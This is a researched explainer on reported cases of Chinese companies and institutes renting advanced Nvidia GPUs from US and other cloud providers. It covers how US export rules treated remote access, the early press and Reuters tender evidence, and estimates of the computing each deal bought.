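# Reported cases of Chinese entities renting advanced GPUs from US cloud providers

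## Why could a Chinese company legally rent a chip it could not buy?

Since 2023, journalists have reported that Chinese companies, universities and state institutes rent advanced American-designed AI chips from cloud companies, some of them American. US export rules have largely barred them from buying those chips since late 2022. The rules did not cover renting because they applied to shipments of goods and transfers of software and technology, and a customer who uses a chip over a network receives none of these.

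### The chips and the rental

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI, because training a model (adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit the data) consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Most of the reported cases concern the A100, the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200), all data-centre GPUs from the American company Nvidia. "Advanced GPU" here means a chip of this class, which US rules bar from sale to China without a licence.

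AI developers need many GPUs, partly for speed and partly for memory. An H100 performs at most about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that peak rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take a single H100 more than 300 years and 10,000 of them 12 days, though in practice the 10,000 would need about a month. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 typically holds 80, so it takes 25 chips just to store the model. The chips must also exchange intermediate results constantly, so the connections between them matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. In its 2026 annual report, Nvidia describes a single liquid-cooled system that links 72 Blackwell GPUs to train and run trillion-parameter models.

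A developer that does not own such machines can rent them from a cloud provider. The customer opens an account, picks a type of machine and a location, and gets a login to a virtual server, which works like the customer's own computer with one or more GPUs inside. The customer sends code and data over the internet, runs the job and downloads the result, which may be a finished model. The chips stay in the provider's building. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service, which an article on the legal site JD Supra describes as running software and storing data on rented servers without having to maintain them.

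Occasional users pay by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. Running 2,300 GPUs for 30 days uses about 1.66 million GPU-hours. Large users reserve capacity for months or years. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. Renting a chip for that long is close to owning it. Tan writes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons, still require the physical chip, but considers the cloud more than sufficient for training leading models and for intelligence analysis.

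### What the controls of 2022 and 2023 covered

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export A100s and H100s to China, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule.

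BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined the controlled chips by performance. A chip fell under the rule if it met two conditions together:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score reached 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Later rules call it total processing performance, or TPP.

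In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The A100 manages 312 trillion at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule only just covered it. The H100 scores roughly three times as much. The rule required a licence to export such a chip to China, re-export it there from a third country or transfer it within China, and BIS said it would presume denial for most applications. The rule also covered related software and technology.

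Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. The A800 calculated as fast as an A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not meet the first condition for control and Nvidia could sell it freely. BIS dropped that condition in October 2023, closing what Fortune (2023) called a loophole. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre products scoring 4,800 or more, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

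The 2023 rule also made the licence requirement depend on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination, a change that mattered more for the cloud business. Nvidia (2023) told investors in its 17 October filing that the requirement applied to any party that was based, or whose ultimate parent was based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could therefore no longer take delivery of H100s in Singapore without a licence. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises.

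"Could not buy" is shorthand for "could not buy without a licence that BIS would normally refuse". The phrase became less accurate in January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review, under set conditions, for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

### Why renting fell outside them

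The legal basis predates the chip controls. In October 2008, BIS received an inquiry about whether the Export Administration Regulations, which it enforces, applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the agency interprets its rules for a given set of facts. BIS wrote that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not become an exporter when a foreign customer took away the results of a computation.

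The letter left some activities under export controls. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals was exporting those items. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Treasury Department sanctions applied separately. None of these restrictions applied to a Chinese internet company training a chatbot.

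In November 2014, BIS extended the reasoning to software that runs on a provider's server. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with foreign users who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but it said technology might be exported.

Both letters predate the chip controls by years, and neither author can have had 10,000-GPU clusters in mind, but the 2022 rule did not override them. The licence requirement applied when a chip moved, and a rented chip stays where it is. In *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, a 2023 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, William Reinsch and Margot Putnam wrote that the controls were meant to keep A100s from being exported to China, yet renting cloud services required no licence.

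When BIS revised the rule in 2023, it voiced concern that China could use rented infrastructure to undermine the controls, according to the response that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sent to the agency. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that BIS asked for public comments instead of restricting cloud providers. CSET advised against controls on American companies serving Chinese customers, arguing in part that the headquarters test already dealt with the danger it ranked highest, which was Chinese cloud companies filling their own data centres abroad with controlled chips.

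In the meantime, according to Tan, BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to licences for exporting chips to foreign data centres, but historically it did not. It had much less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if that company has a foreign parent.

On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began to require licences for chips used in data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies large amounts of computing power. Lawyers differ slightly on how legally safe earlier deals were. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that US export controls previously did not bar data centres from offering such access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access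 and Advanced IC Design* (2026) warns that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Calling a past rental legal therefore means that it was legal under the interpretation BIS had published since 2009.

### Four facts that sort the cases

Press reports tend to conflate different arrangements. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know who the customer is, who owns the chips, where they are located, and whether the customer sought the deal, signed it, or used the computing power.

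The customer is whoever ultimately uses the GPUs, which may not be the party on the contract, since intermediaries buy cloud access and pass it on. The customer's identity matters because some Chinese organisations are on the Entity List, a BIS list of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Who owns the chips determines whether an American cloud company is involved. Nvidia sells to cloud companies all over the world, so the owner of an Nvidia chip may not be American. Where the chips are located determines which US powers apply. Location is independent of ownership, since an American provider may well keep its GPUs in Singapore.

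The stage of the deal is the easiest of the four to leave out of a summary by mistake. A public notice inviting bids for GPU access is good evidence that the buyer wanted it, and a notice naming a winner is evidence of an award, but neither proves that anyone used the GPUs.

The invented headline "Shanghai start-up trains AI on US chips in the cloud" would be accurate in each of the following situations. Each reflects the rules in force between November 2023 and November 2026.

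| Cloud provider | Where the chips stand | Licence to acquire the chips | Licence to rent them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Malaysia | Required, because of the provider's headquarters | Not required |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | Not required | Not required |
| American | Virginia | Not required | Not required |

Only the bottom row involves a US cloud provider. If the American company served the start-up from a data centre in Singapore, the headline would still be true, but the chips would be outside the United States.

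Real reports can also leave ownership unclear. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech reached about 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan also writes that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have trained models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centres. In that case Tan gives the location but not the owner, which could be Chinese, Malaysian or American.

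Tan finds solid evidence of Chinese firms renting chips in third countries but very limited information about rentals inside the United States, and suggests that Chinese companies prefer to stay out of reach of US intelligence collection. Tan classifies rentals by the location of the chips, so rentals from American companies' foreign data centres count as third-country rentals. The limited information about rentals inside the United States therefore does not imply that evidence about American providers is limited.

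### GPUs by the hour, models by the token

Cloud companies also sell access to AI models that they or a partner have already trained, and reports often mention this alongside GPU rental. The customer sends text to the model, gets text back, and pays by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of one. Both services run on GPUs, but a customer buying tokens does not control the chips and cannot load a different model onto them or use them to train a new one from scratch. Someone renting the GPUs can do both, and keeps the resulting model when the rental ends.

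Renting GPUs and querying a hosted model differed little in legality. Renting GPUs resembles the raw computing capacity in the 2009 opinion, while querying a hosted model looks more like the hosted software in the 2014 one, and BIS saw no export of software there either. But the difference matters a great deal for judging what a Chinese customer gained. Access to a strong American model may help a university write code or analyse documents, and the model's answers can be used to train another model. It does not supply the computing power needed for that training, which the chip controls were meant to withhold. Nobody can convert a sum spent on tokens into a number of GPUs without knowing how the provider runs the model.

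The two largest American providers, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, sell both products, along with ordinary storage and web hosting. A report that a Chinese institute bought "AWS services" could refer to any of these. A case counts as a GPU rental only if the report includes a more specific detail, such as a named chip, a type of server that contains one, or a number of GPU-hours.

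## What did the earliest press reports establish?

Five months after the October 2022 controls, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were finding ways around them. Eleanor Olcott, Qianer Liu and Demetri Sevastopulo wrote the article, *Chinese AI groups use cloud services to evade US chip export controls*, which a Hoover Institution round-up of China coverage dates to 8 March 2023. In July 2024 the news site The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The best-sourced rental in this early reporting probably had a Chinese supplier, while Google and Microsoft appear mainly as companies offering to rent out chips.

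### What the Financial Times reported

The main example was iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company that the US government had blacklisted in 2019. Two employees with direct knowledge told the newspaper that iFlytek was renting access to A100s, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. According to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary on a cryptocurrency news site, the employees said the ban on buying chips was not a problem because iFlytek could rent them and train on other companies' clusters. They said renting was expensive, but considered long-term use of a chip effectively equivalent to owning it. iFlytek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

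That is fairly good evidence that iFlytek used rented A100s, because the two employees were describing their own company's use of the chips, not a plan to get them. It is weak evidence about anything else. Neither Slashdot's extract nor ForkLog's summary gives a number of chips, contract dates or a supplier's name, and the employees were anonymous.

SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that the US government blacklisted at the same time as iFlytek, often appears next to iFlytek in accounts of Chinese cloud use. The claims about SenseTime had more sources, but they concerned hardware purchases rather than cloud rentals. Three senior employees said that SenseTime had used intermediaries to purchase banned American components, and ForkLog adds that it bought equipment through subsidiaries that were not on the blacklist. SenseTime replied that it strictly complied with the laws on domestic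 and foreign trade.

The article also described AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former employees of Nvidia and of Alibaba's cloud business, which charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, or $1.25 per GPU-hour. At that rate, 1,000 A100s would cost $900,000 for 30 days, if AI-Galaxy had that many. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says AI-Galaxy had bought its chips before the ban. It also says an executive at a Shenzhen cloud provider that rented out A100s reported that many customers had approached the provider through shell companies. If that is right, even the provider may not have known who was using its chips.

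A US Commerce Department spokesperson did not address any of the cases, saying that BIS vigorously investigates potential violations but does not comment on specific allegations, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. It is far from clear that the iFlytek rental was a violation, although the newspaper's headline called the practice evasion. An export-control expert in Washington told the paper that the rules did not reach cloud providers, even if they used restricted chips, unless the technology was used in weapons of mass destruction. That matches the position BIS published in 2009.

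### Was any of the suppliers American?

Sorted by customer, owner, location and stage, the claims in the article look like this:

| Case | Customer | Owner of the chips | Where the chips stood | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Other companies, not named | Not stated, probably China | In use, according to two employees |
| SenseTime | SenseTime | SenseTime or its subsidiaries | Not stated, probably China | Bought, not rented |
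| AI-Galaxy | Not named | AI-Galaxy | Not stated, probably China | Offered at a published price |
| Unnamed US company | Not named | Not stated, presumably the US company | Not stated | Offered |

The article identified no American supplier by name. The last row of the table comes from *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, which says an unnamed US company had offered Chinese firms cloud access to A100s. One employee said the company's lawyers believed the export controls did not limit cloud computing. So at least one American company had apparently decided by early 2023 that it could sell this access. But the evidence comes from a single anonymous employee, and the summary does not connect the offer to iFlytek or any other customer.

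Most of the clues about iFlytek's own supplier point to China. Trivium China's *Hidden in the cloud* (2023), a briefing on Chinese technology policy published within days of the article, read it as a story about state-backed cloud providers helping blacklisted companies. That reading was probably based on comments that also appear in ForkLog's summary. A person close to iFlytek said that the US restrictions had encouraged the spread of state-backed computing clusters, which could accumulate Nvidia chips and rent them to blacklisted companies. A government official in Zhejiang province confirmed that local authorities and companies were building AI computing centres that would let sanctioned firms keep working. In that summary, neither source said that iFlytek rented from such a cluster.

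CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in May 2023, was more careful. It mentions a media report, apparently the same article, about a "problematic actor" using controlled chips through a cloud provider, and notes that the reporting gave no evidence that the provider was based outside China. It also cites China's rules on sending data abroad as a reason to expect a Chinese provider, because they encouraged companies to store data and train models at home. It says Chinese firms might turn to foreign clouds later, if export controls created a large enough gap between the chips available in China and elsewhere.

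Washington's options depended on the supplier's nationality. CSET explained that under existing regulations, BIS could control a cloud service only through the rules on "US persons", which cover American citizens wherever they are, American companies and anyone located in the United States. BIS arguably had the legal authority to forbid US persons to provide such services to China, although it had not done so. It had no comparable authority over a Chinese provider that employed no Americans. If iFlytek was training its models on a state-backed cluster in China, a ban on American cloud companies serving Chinese customers would not have affected it.

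iFlytek is still renting. In September 2025 it redirected 2.4 billion yuan ($337 million) of a planned share sale from working capital to renting domestic AI computing power, according to Caixin's *iFlytek Redirects $337 Million to Boost Domestic AI Computing Amid U.S. Sanctions* (2025). This fits the picture of a company that gets its computing power at home, though it cannot settle whose A100s iFlytek was using two and a half years earlier.

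### How easily could Chinese customers rent A100s at home?

The earliest reports suggest that Chinese companies could rent advanced GPUs quite easily. In July 2023, Schneider, Fist and Heim wrote in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that anyone could rent A100s from Alibaba's cloud at competitive prices. CSET's *U.S. Looks to Restrict China's Access to Cloud Computing* quotes CSET analyst Emily Weinstein, who told the Wall Street Journal that same month that a Chinese company could get A100 access from any cloud provider and that this was entirely legal.

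Prices later fell below the $10 that AI-Galaxy had charged. TrendForce (2024) summarises a second Financial Times report, from September of that year, in which four small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar services from American providers cost about $10. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small providers, before discounts. The Financial Times thought the availability of these chips suggested widespread smuggling and a busy resale market.

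A Chinese start-up that needed a few dozen A100s therefore had little reason to go to an American company to save money. An American provider was more likely to attract customers by offering newer chips or more chips in one place. The more powerful H100 came under export controls before Nvidia had begun to ship it in quantity, so Chinese providers had little chance to stock up on it legally. According to the September 2024 report, the small Chinese providers it described had obtained some H100s anyway.

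### What The Information reported about Google and Microsoft

On 17 July 2024, The Information published *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, by Juro Osawa and Aaron Holmes. They wrote that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering to rent Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, for use in data centres outside China. The chips on offer included H100s. The article's date is inferred from Reuters' *Google, Microsoft facilitate Nvidia AI chip access for Chinese firms* (2024), which appeared on Thursday 18 July and places the article on the Wednesday.

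They added that a sector of smaller companies specialised in renting out Nvidia-powered servers, and that Chinese customers could use these too. The industry now calls such companies neoclouds. Some were based in the United States but many were European or Asian, so their Chinese customers were not necessarily renting from an American company.

The most detailed episode concerned Google. According to a passage quoted in Raines's *Big tech is delighted to rent American chips to Chinese companies*, Google Cloud's Asia Pacific team contacted a prominent, unnamed Chinese start-up in the summer of 2023 and offered it servers in Europe with A100s and H100s. The start-up develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. No deal followed. The account came from one person with direct knowledge of the talks.

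In this case, the chips' owner and rough location are known. The customer is known only by type, and nothing shows that it used any computing time. The episode is better evidence about Google than about China's computing power, because Google's sales staff sought a Chinese AI developer as a customer for chips that Nvidia could not have sold it without a licence.

The claim about Microsoft came from someone at the company who knew the services and someone directly involved in selling them. They said Microsoft offered Chinese customers servers with A100s and H100s through data centres outside China. The second source's mention of sales suggests that some customers had signed up, and it would be surprising if none had. But neither the passage that Raines quotes nor the Reuters report names a Microsoft customer or a country, or gives a number of chips.

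Outlets that repeated the claims tended to state them more firmly. Asia Times opened by stating that Chinese firms "still have access" to high-end Nvidia chips through Google's and Microsoft's servers, whereas The Information had described offers and the possibility of access. The Information's own headline was already somewhat firmer than its report, since "help Chinese firms skirt" a ban suggests that this has happened. An offer shows that a provider considers the business legal and wants it, but a report establishes a rental only if it also shows that a customer accepted.

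The companies said little in public. Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Akash Sriram of Reuters wrote in *Google, Microsoft offer Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, the Information reports* that Google let customers in China use servers outside mainland China and was confident that its services complied with US export controls. According to Sriram, The Information had this from a person familiar with the matter, while Asia Times attributed it to Google. Sriram's more cautious version makes the remark second-hand.

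### What was known by the summer of 2024

By then, anyone following the subject knew that Chinese companies rented chips they were not allowed to buy. The price of an A100 server and the legal reasoning behind the rentals were both public.

The early reports said much less about who was renting from American companies. The clearest exception was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two people told The Information for an earlier article that ByteDance had been renting Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle. In the same article, two people involved in the talks said that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers. Asia Times, citing The Information, wrote that two US providers had declined to serve ByteDance and China Telecom because they thought such deals went against the spirit of the export controls.

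These reports did not allow anyone to estimate a total, because they gave hourly prices but no count of GPU-hours sold, and Google and Microsoft had disclosed no figures on Chinese use of their chips. The reports also relied heavily on anonymous insiders, whose statements outsiders could not check. Reuters was the first to report on a different kind of evidence, tender documents in which Chinese institutions stated under their own names what they wanted to buy and, in some cases, what they had paid.

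## What did Chinese procurement tenders show about the use of AWS and Azure?

Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld's *Exclusive-Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Reuters, August 2024) used public purchasing records to identify at least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American chips or AI models through the cloud. Only Shenzhen University, which spent about $28,000, is a fairly firm case of a buyer paying for advanced GPUs at AWS or Azure. The buyers that named Azure wanted OpenAI's models, not GPUs.

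### How the reporters used tenders

Chinese public bodies announce many of their purchases online. The invitation to bid often includes a budget, and the later notice naming the winner often includes the price. By law, the agency must verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before announcing it as the winner, according to a later Reuters article, Baptista's *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.)

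Tsinghua University's *清华大学高性能 GPU算力服务公开招标公告* (2024), a call for bids on "high-performance GPU computing services", is typical of tenders to rent GPUs. The university wanted eight servers with eight GPUs each for 120 continuous days, to train and test large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images. It budgeted 2.8 million yuan for the 184,320 GPU-hours, or up to about 15 yuan ($2.13) per GPU-hour.

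The notice gives the buyer, purpose, quantity and budget, but not the chip model or who owns the chips. Its summary of the order refers bidders to the full tender documents for the technical requirements. The notice excludes bids offering imported services, so a foreign cloud is an unlikely host. Reuters did not include this tender in its list, but did include an earlier, smaller one from the same university.

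Reuters' *China's military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (January 2024) had already used such records to trace small batches of banned chips to Chinese military bodies, universities and state AI institutes, which had bought them from largely unknown suppliers. For the August article on cloud services, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents that buyers had posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. Reuters found the 11 organisations this way, and nobody knows how many others there were.

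Four of the 11 entities named AWS. Baptista and colleagues write for Reuters that these four used Chinese intermediaries instead of dealing with AWS directly, but they name the intermediary in only two cases, and one of the four says it never bought anything. Having an AWS account was not unusual in itself, since the research firm IDC ranked AWS as the sixth-largest cloud provider in China.

### The 11 buyers

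Reuters published a list of the buyers with the article. In the table below, a dash means the list gives no sum or name.

| Buyer | What it sought, and when | Sum in yuan | Cloud named | Supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Servers with A100s and H100s, March 2024 | 200,000 | AWS | Yunda Technology | Paid for the account |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s, August 2023 | 85,000 | AWS | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | Paid; AWS denies that restricted chips were involved |
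| Zhejiang Lab | Computing power for its own language model, April 2024 | 184,000 | AWS | – | No purchase, according to the lab |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas account for using Claude 3, April 2024 | 600,000 | AWS | – | Paid; access to Claude unconfirmed |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens for OpenAI models, April 2024 | – | Azure | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Supplier on record in May 2024 |
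| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI models, May 2023 | – | Azure | – | Unknown |
| Suzhou Institute of Advanced Research, University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each, March 2024 | – | None | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Supplier on record in April 2024 |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months, April 2024 | 196,000 | None | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | Paid |
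| Tsinghua University | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each, November 2023 | Almost 500,000 | None | Beijing Parallel Technology | Contract awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s, June 2024 | – | None | – | Unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year cloud account with access to A100s, no date given | – | None | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology | Contract awarded |

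Six of the buyers named an American provider. Three of them wanted access to AI models. The other three, Shenzhen University, the Fujian college and Zhejiang Lab, may have rented GPUs from the provider they named.

### Three possible GPU rentals from AWS

Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, wrote in a tender that it intended to spend 184,000 yuan at AWS because Alibaba's cloud could not supply enough computing power for GeoGPT, a language model it was building. The lab later told Reuters that it had not gone through with the purchase, and gave no reason. Reuters could not confirm this independently. Reuters' account of the tender does not mention a particular chip, so it would be doubtful that this was a GPU rental even if the lab had paid. The tender is more interesting as a sign that computing power was short in China, although other reports from the period describe A100s as easy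 to rent there.

The Fujian college, a vocational school backed by the provincial government, spent 85,000 yuan (about $11,900) on an AWS account that would give it access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s. That number probably comes from AWS's own advertising. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 P4d instances* describes clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and Amazon told customers in a press release that they could scale up to over 4,000. A customer who rents a single server with eight A100s in such a cluster can truthfully claim access to a cluster of that size.

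The college's contract was too small to pay for much use of a cluster. Four thousand A100s fill 500 servers, and AWS's list price for each server was $32.77 an hour. At that rate, the entire contract would have paid for about 44 minutes on the full cluster.

The college probably did not rent advanced GPUs. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that most of the small tender was for skills training and that the cloud services part "did not use any of the restricted AI chips". AWS has an interest in denying a rental, but it is also better placed than anyone to know what ran on the account. The college's stated purpose, training people in cloud computing, fits AWS's explanation. Neither the college nor its supplier replied to Reuters.

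Shenzhen University's case is stronger. The university is on record as having spent 200,000 yuan on an AWS account, through an intermediary called Yunda Technology, to gain access to servers with A100s and H100s. Reuters printed no denial from AWS comparable to the one about the Fujian college. That is slight evidence that the rental was real, although a company may have other reasons not to comment on a customer. The project and the location of the servers are unknown.

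### What 200,000 yuan could rent

Reuters converted the sum to $27,996. CloudPrice's *p5.48xlarge*, a snapshot of AWS prices from 26 July 2024, lists a server with eight H100s at $98.32 an hour in the United States. At that price, the budget would cover about 285 hours, or just under 12 days, for a total of about 2,280 GPU-hours.

The price depends on the chip and the location. CloudOptimo's *EC2 Instance Type*, a price list from August 2024, gives a price of about $123 for the same H100 server in Tokyo. A customer in Shenzhen might prefer Tokyo because it is closer. A100s were much cheaper.

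| Server | Price per hour | Days of use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, United States | $98.32 | 11.9 | 2,278 |
| Eight H100s, Tokyo | $123.20 | 9.5 | 1,818 |
| Eight A100s, United States | $32.77 | 35.6 | 6,834 |

These figures assume that Yunda passed on all the money and that the university spent it only on GPUs. An intermediary's margin or storage charges would reduce them. A discount would increase them, since AWS charges less to customers who commit for a long period or accept interruptions. The H100 prices date from a few months after the March tender, but AWS did not change such prices often. *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*, an article from the launch of the A100 server in 2020, lists the server at $32.77 an hour, the same price as in the 2024 snapshot.

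Shenzhen University's budget would last longer at the current price. AWS cut the hourly price of the H100 server by 44% from June 2025, according to its *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025). By September 2026 the price was $55.04, according to a comparison of cloud prices in *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI research tool. At that price, the budget would last 21 days.

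Either way, it is a small amount of computing. At an H100's peak rate, 2,280 GPU-hours yield roughly 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of a training run of 10^25 operations. That is enough for a research group to adapt an existing model or train small ones, but not to train a leading model from scratch.

### AI models through AWS and Azure

The largest purchase naming an American provider was for access to an AI model, not GPUs. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA spent 600,000 yuan, about $84,000, on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, a model from the American company Anthropic. EDA stands for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips, and the state-backed centre helps Chinese companies turn chip designs into products. The purchase makes up more than half of the 1,069,000 yuan in the four AWS tenders.

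The centre could in principle have rented GPUs through the account, but its stated purpose was to use Claude. Whether it did so is uncertain, because Anthropic told Reuters that it does not allow customers in China to access the model. The centre did not respond to questions.

Both Azure tenders also concerned models. Sichuan University was building a generative AI platform and bought 40 million tokens (roughly 30 million English words) for OpenAI models on Azure. The state-owned car maker Chongqing Changan Automobile was looking for a Microsoft-authorised reseller to set up accounts and connect the models to its own systems. Reuters could not determine whether Changan went ahead.

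Neither Azure tender was for GPUs, so they add nothing to The Information's report about Azure's offers of Nvidia chips.

### Who hosted the other A100s?

In the documents that Reuters found, the remaining five organisations asked for A100s without naming a cloud provider. Four of these tenders were clearly for rented computing. The China Coal Research Institute's is less clear, because Reuters lists it under cloud services but writes that the institute wanted to "purchase" four servers.

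In four of the cases a Chinese supplier is known, but the supplier may not own the GPUs. Shenzhen University's supplier was also Chinese, and the chips would have looked as domestic as the others if the university's tender had not mentioned AWS. Some of the five could therefore have used an American cloud without the records showing it.

USTC's Suzhou institute made the biggest request, for 500 servers that would contain 4,000 A100s, many times as many as Tsinghua and SUSTech sought together. Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management supplied the order, and Reuters could not determine which cloud it used. The company's name suggests that it runs a computing centre in Hefei, where USTC has its main campus, so the chips may well have been there. Reuters gives neither a price nor a duration, so its report doesn't show how many GPU-hours the institute requested.

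SUSTech paid 196,000 yuan, about $27,400, to use a server with eight A100s for four months. Taking four months as 120 days, that is 2,880 hours of server time, or 23,040 GPU-hours. The price works out to $9.53 an hour for the whole server, or $1.19 per GPU-hour.

| Offer | Price per hour for eight A100s | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, on demand | $32.77 | $4.10 |
| AWS, three-year reservation | $11.57 | $1.45 |
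| AI-Galaxy, Shanghai, 2023 | $10.00 | $1.25 |
| SUSTech's contract, 2024 | $9.53 | $1.19 |
| Small Chinese providers, 2024 | About $6 | About $0.75 |

At AWS's on-demand price, four months would have cost more than $94,000. SUSTech paid less than a third of that, which was also below the rate AWS advertised at launch for three-year reservations. A Chinese intermediary could only have offered that price on AWS machines by losing money or negotiating an unusually large discount. SUSTech's price is close to what AI-Galaxy charged, so the most likely host is a Chinese company with its own A100s.

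This reasoning works better against AWS than against American providers in general. In the Financial Times comparison that Tom's Hardware summarised, American companies charged about $10 an hour for a similar server, far below AWS's list price. That figure is presumably based on neocloud prices. An American neocloud could therefore have supplied SUSTech at roughly the price SUSTech paid, although the local supplier would have had little or no margin.

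Shenzhen University and SUSTech are in the same city and spent almost the same amount within about a month of each other, but SUSTech got 23,040 A100-hours, more than three times as many as Shenzhen University could have bought at AWS's list price. Shenzhen University must have had a reason other than price for choosing AWS. Plausible reasons include access to H100s and the freedom to rent a server for a few hours at a time.

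### What a tender can and cannot prove

Tenders are easier to check than claims from the anonymous insiders behind most of the earlier reporting, and the buyers had no reason to exaggerate for a journalist. When a document also records a payment, as Shenzhen University's does, it is good evidence that a transaction took place.

However, Reuters published no usage records for any of the 11 organisations. Even a completed purchase of a cloud account does not show how the account was used, because the customer can spend the balance on other services.

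Academic papers can sometimes show which chips were used, because researchers often describe the hardware they trained on. Reporters reviewed both papers and tenders for Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* (December 2025), and found one paper in which researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities had trained a model on four H200s. Such a paper shows that the chips were used, but it may not reveal whether the researchers owned or rented them.

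Private companies do not have to publish tenders, so a search of tender records could not have uncovered ByteDance's rental from Oracle. Such a search finds orders from universities and state institutes, which tend to be small, so an estimate of the whole market based on these tenders would probably be too low.

Some public purchases are also hard to spot. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, studied Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million. Buyers often placed Nvidia GPUs inside large orders for many products, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). In a longer study from September, C4ADS (2026) acknowledges that it counted only chips named explicitly in documents, so its total is almost certainly too low. Rentals are even easier to miss, because a buyer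 can simply order "computing services".

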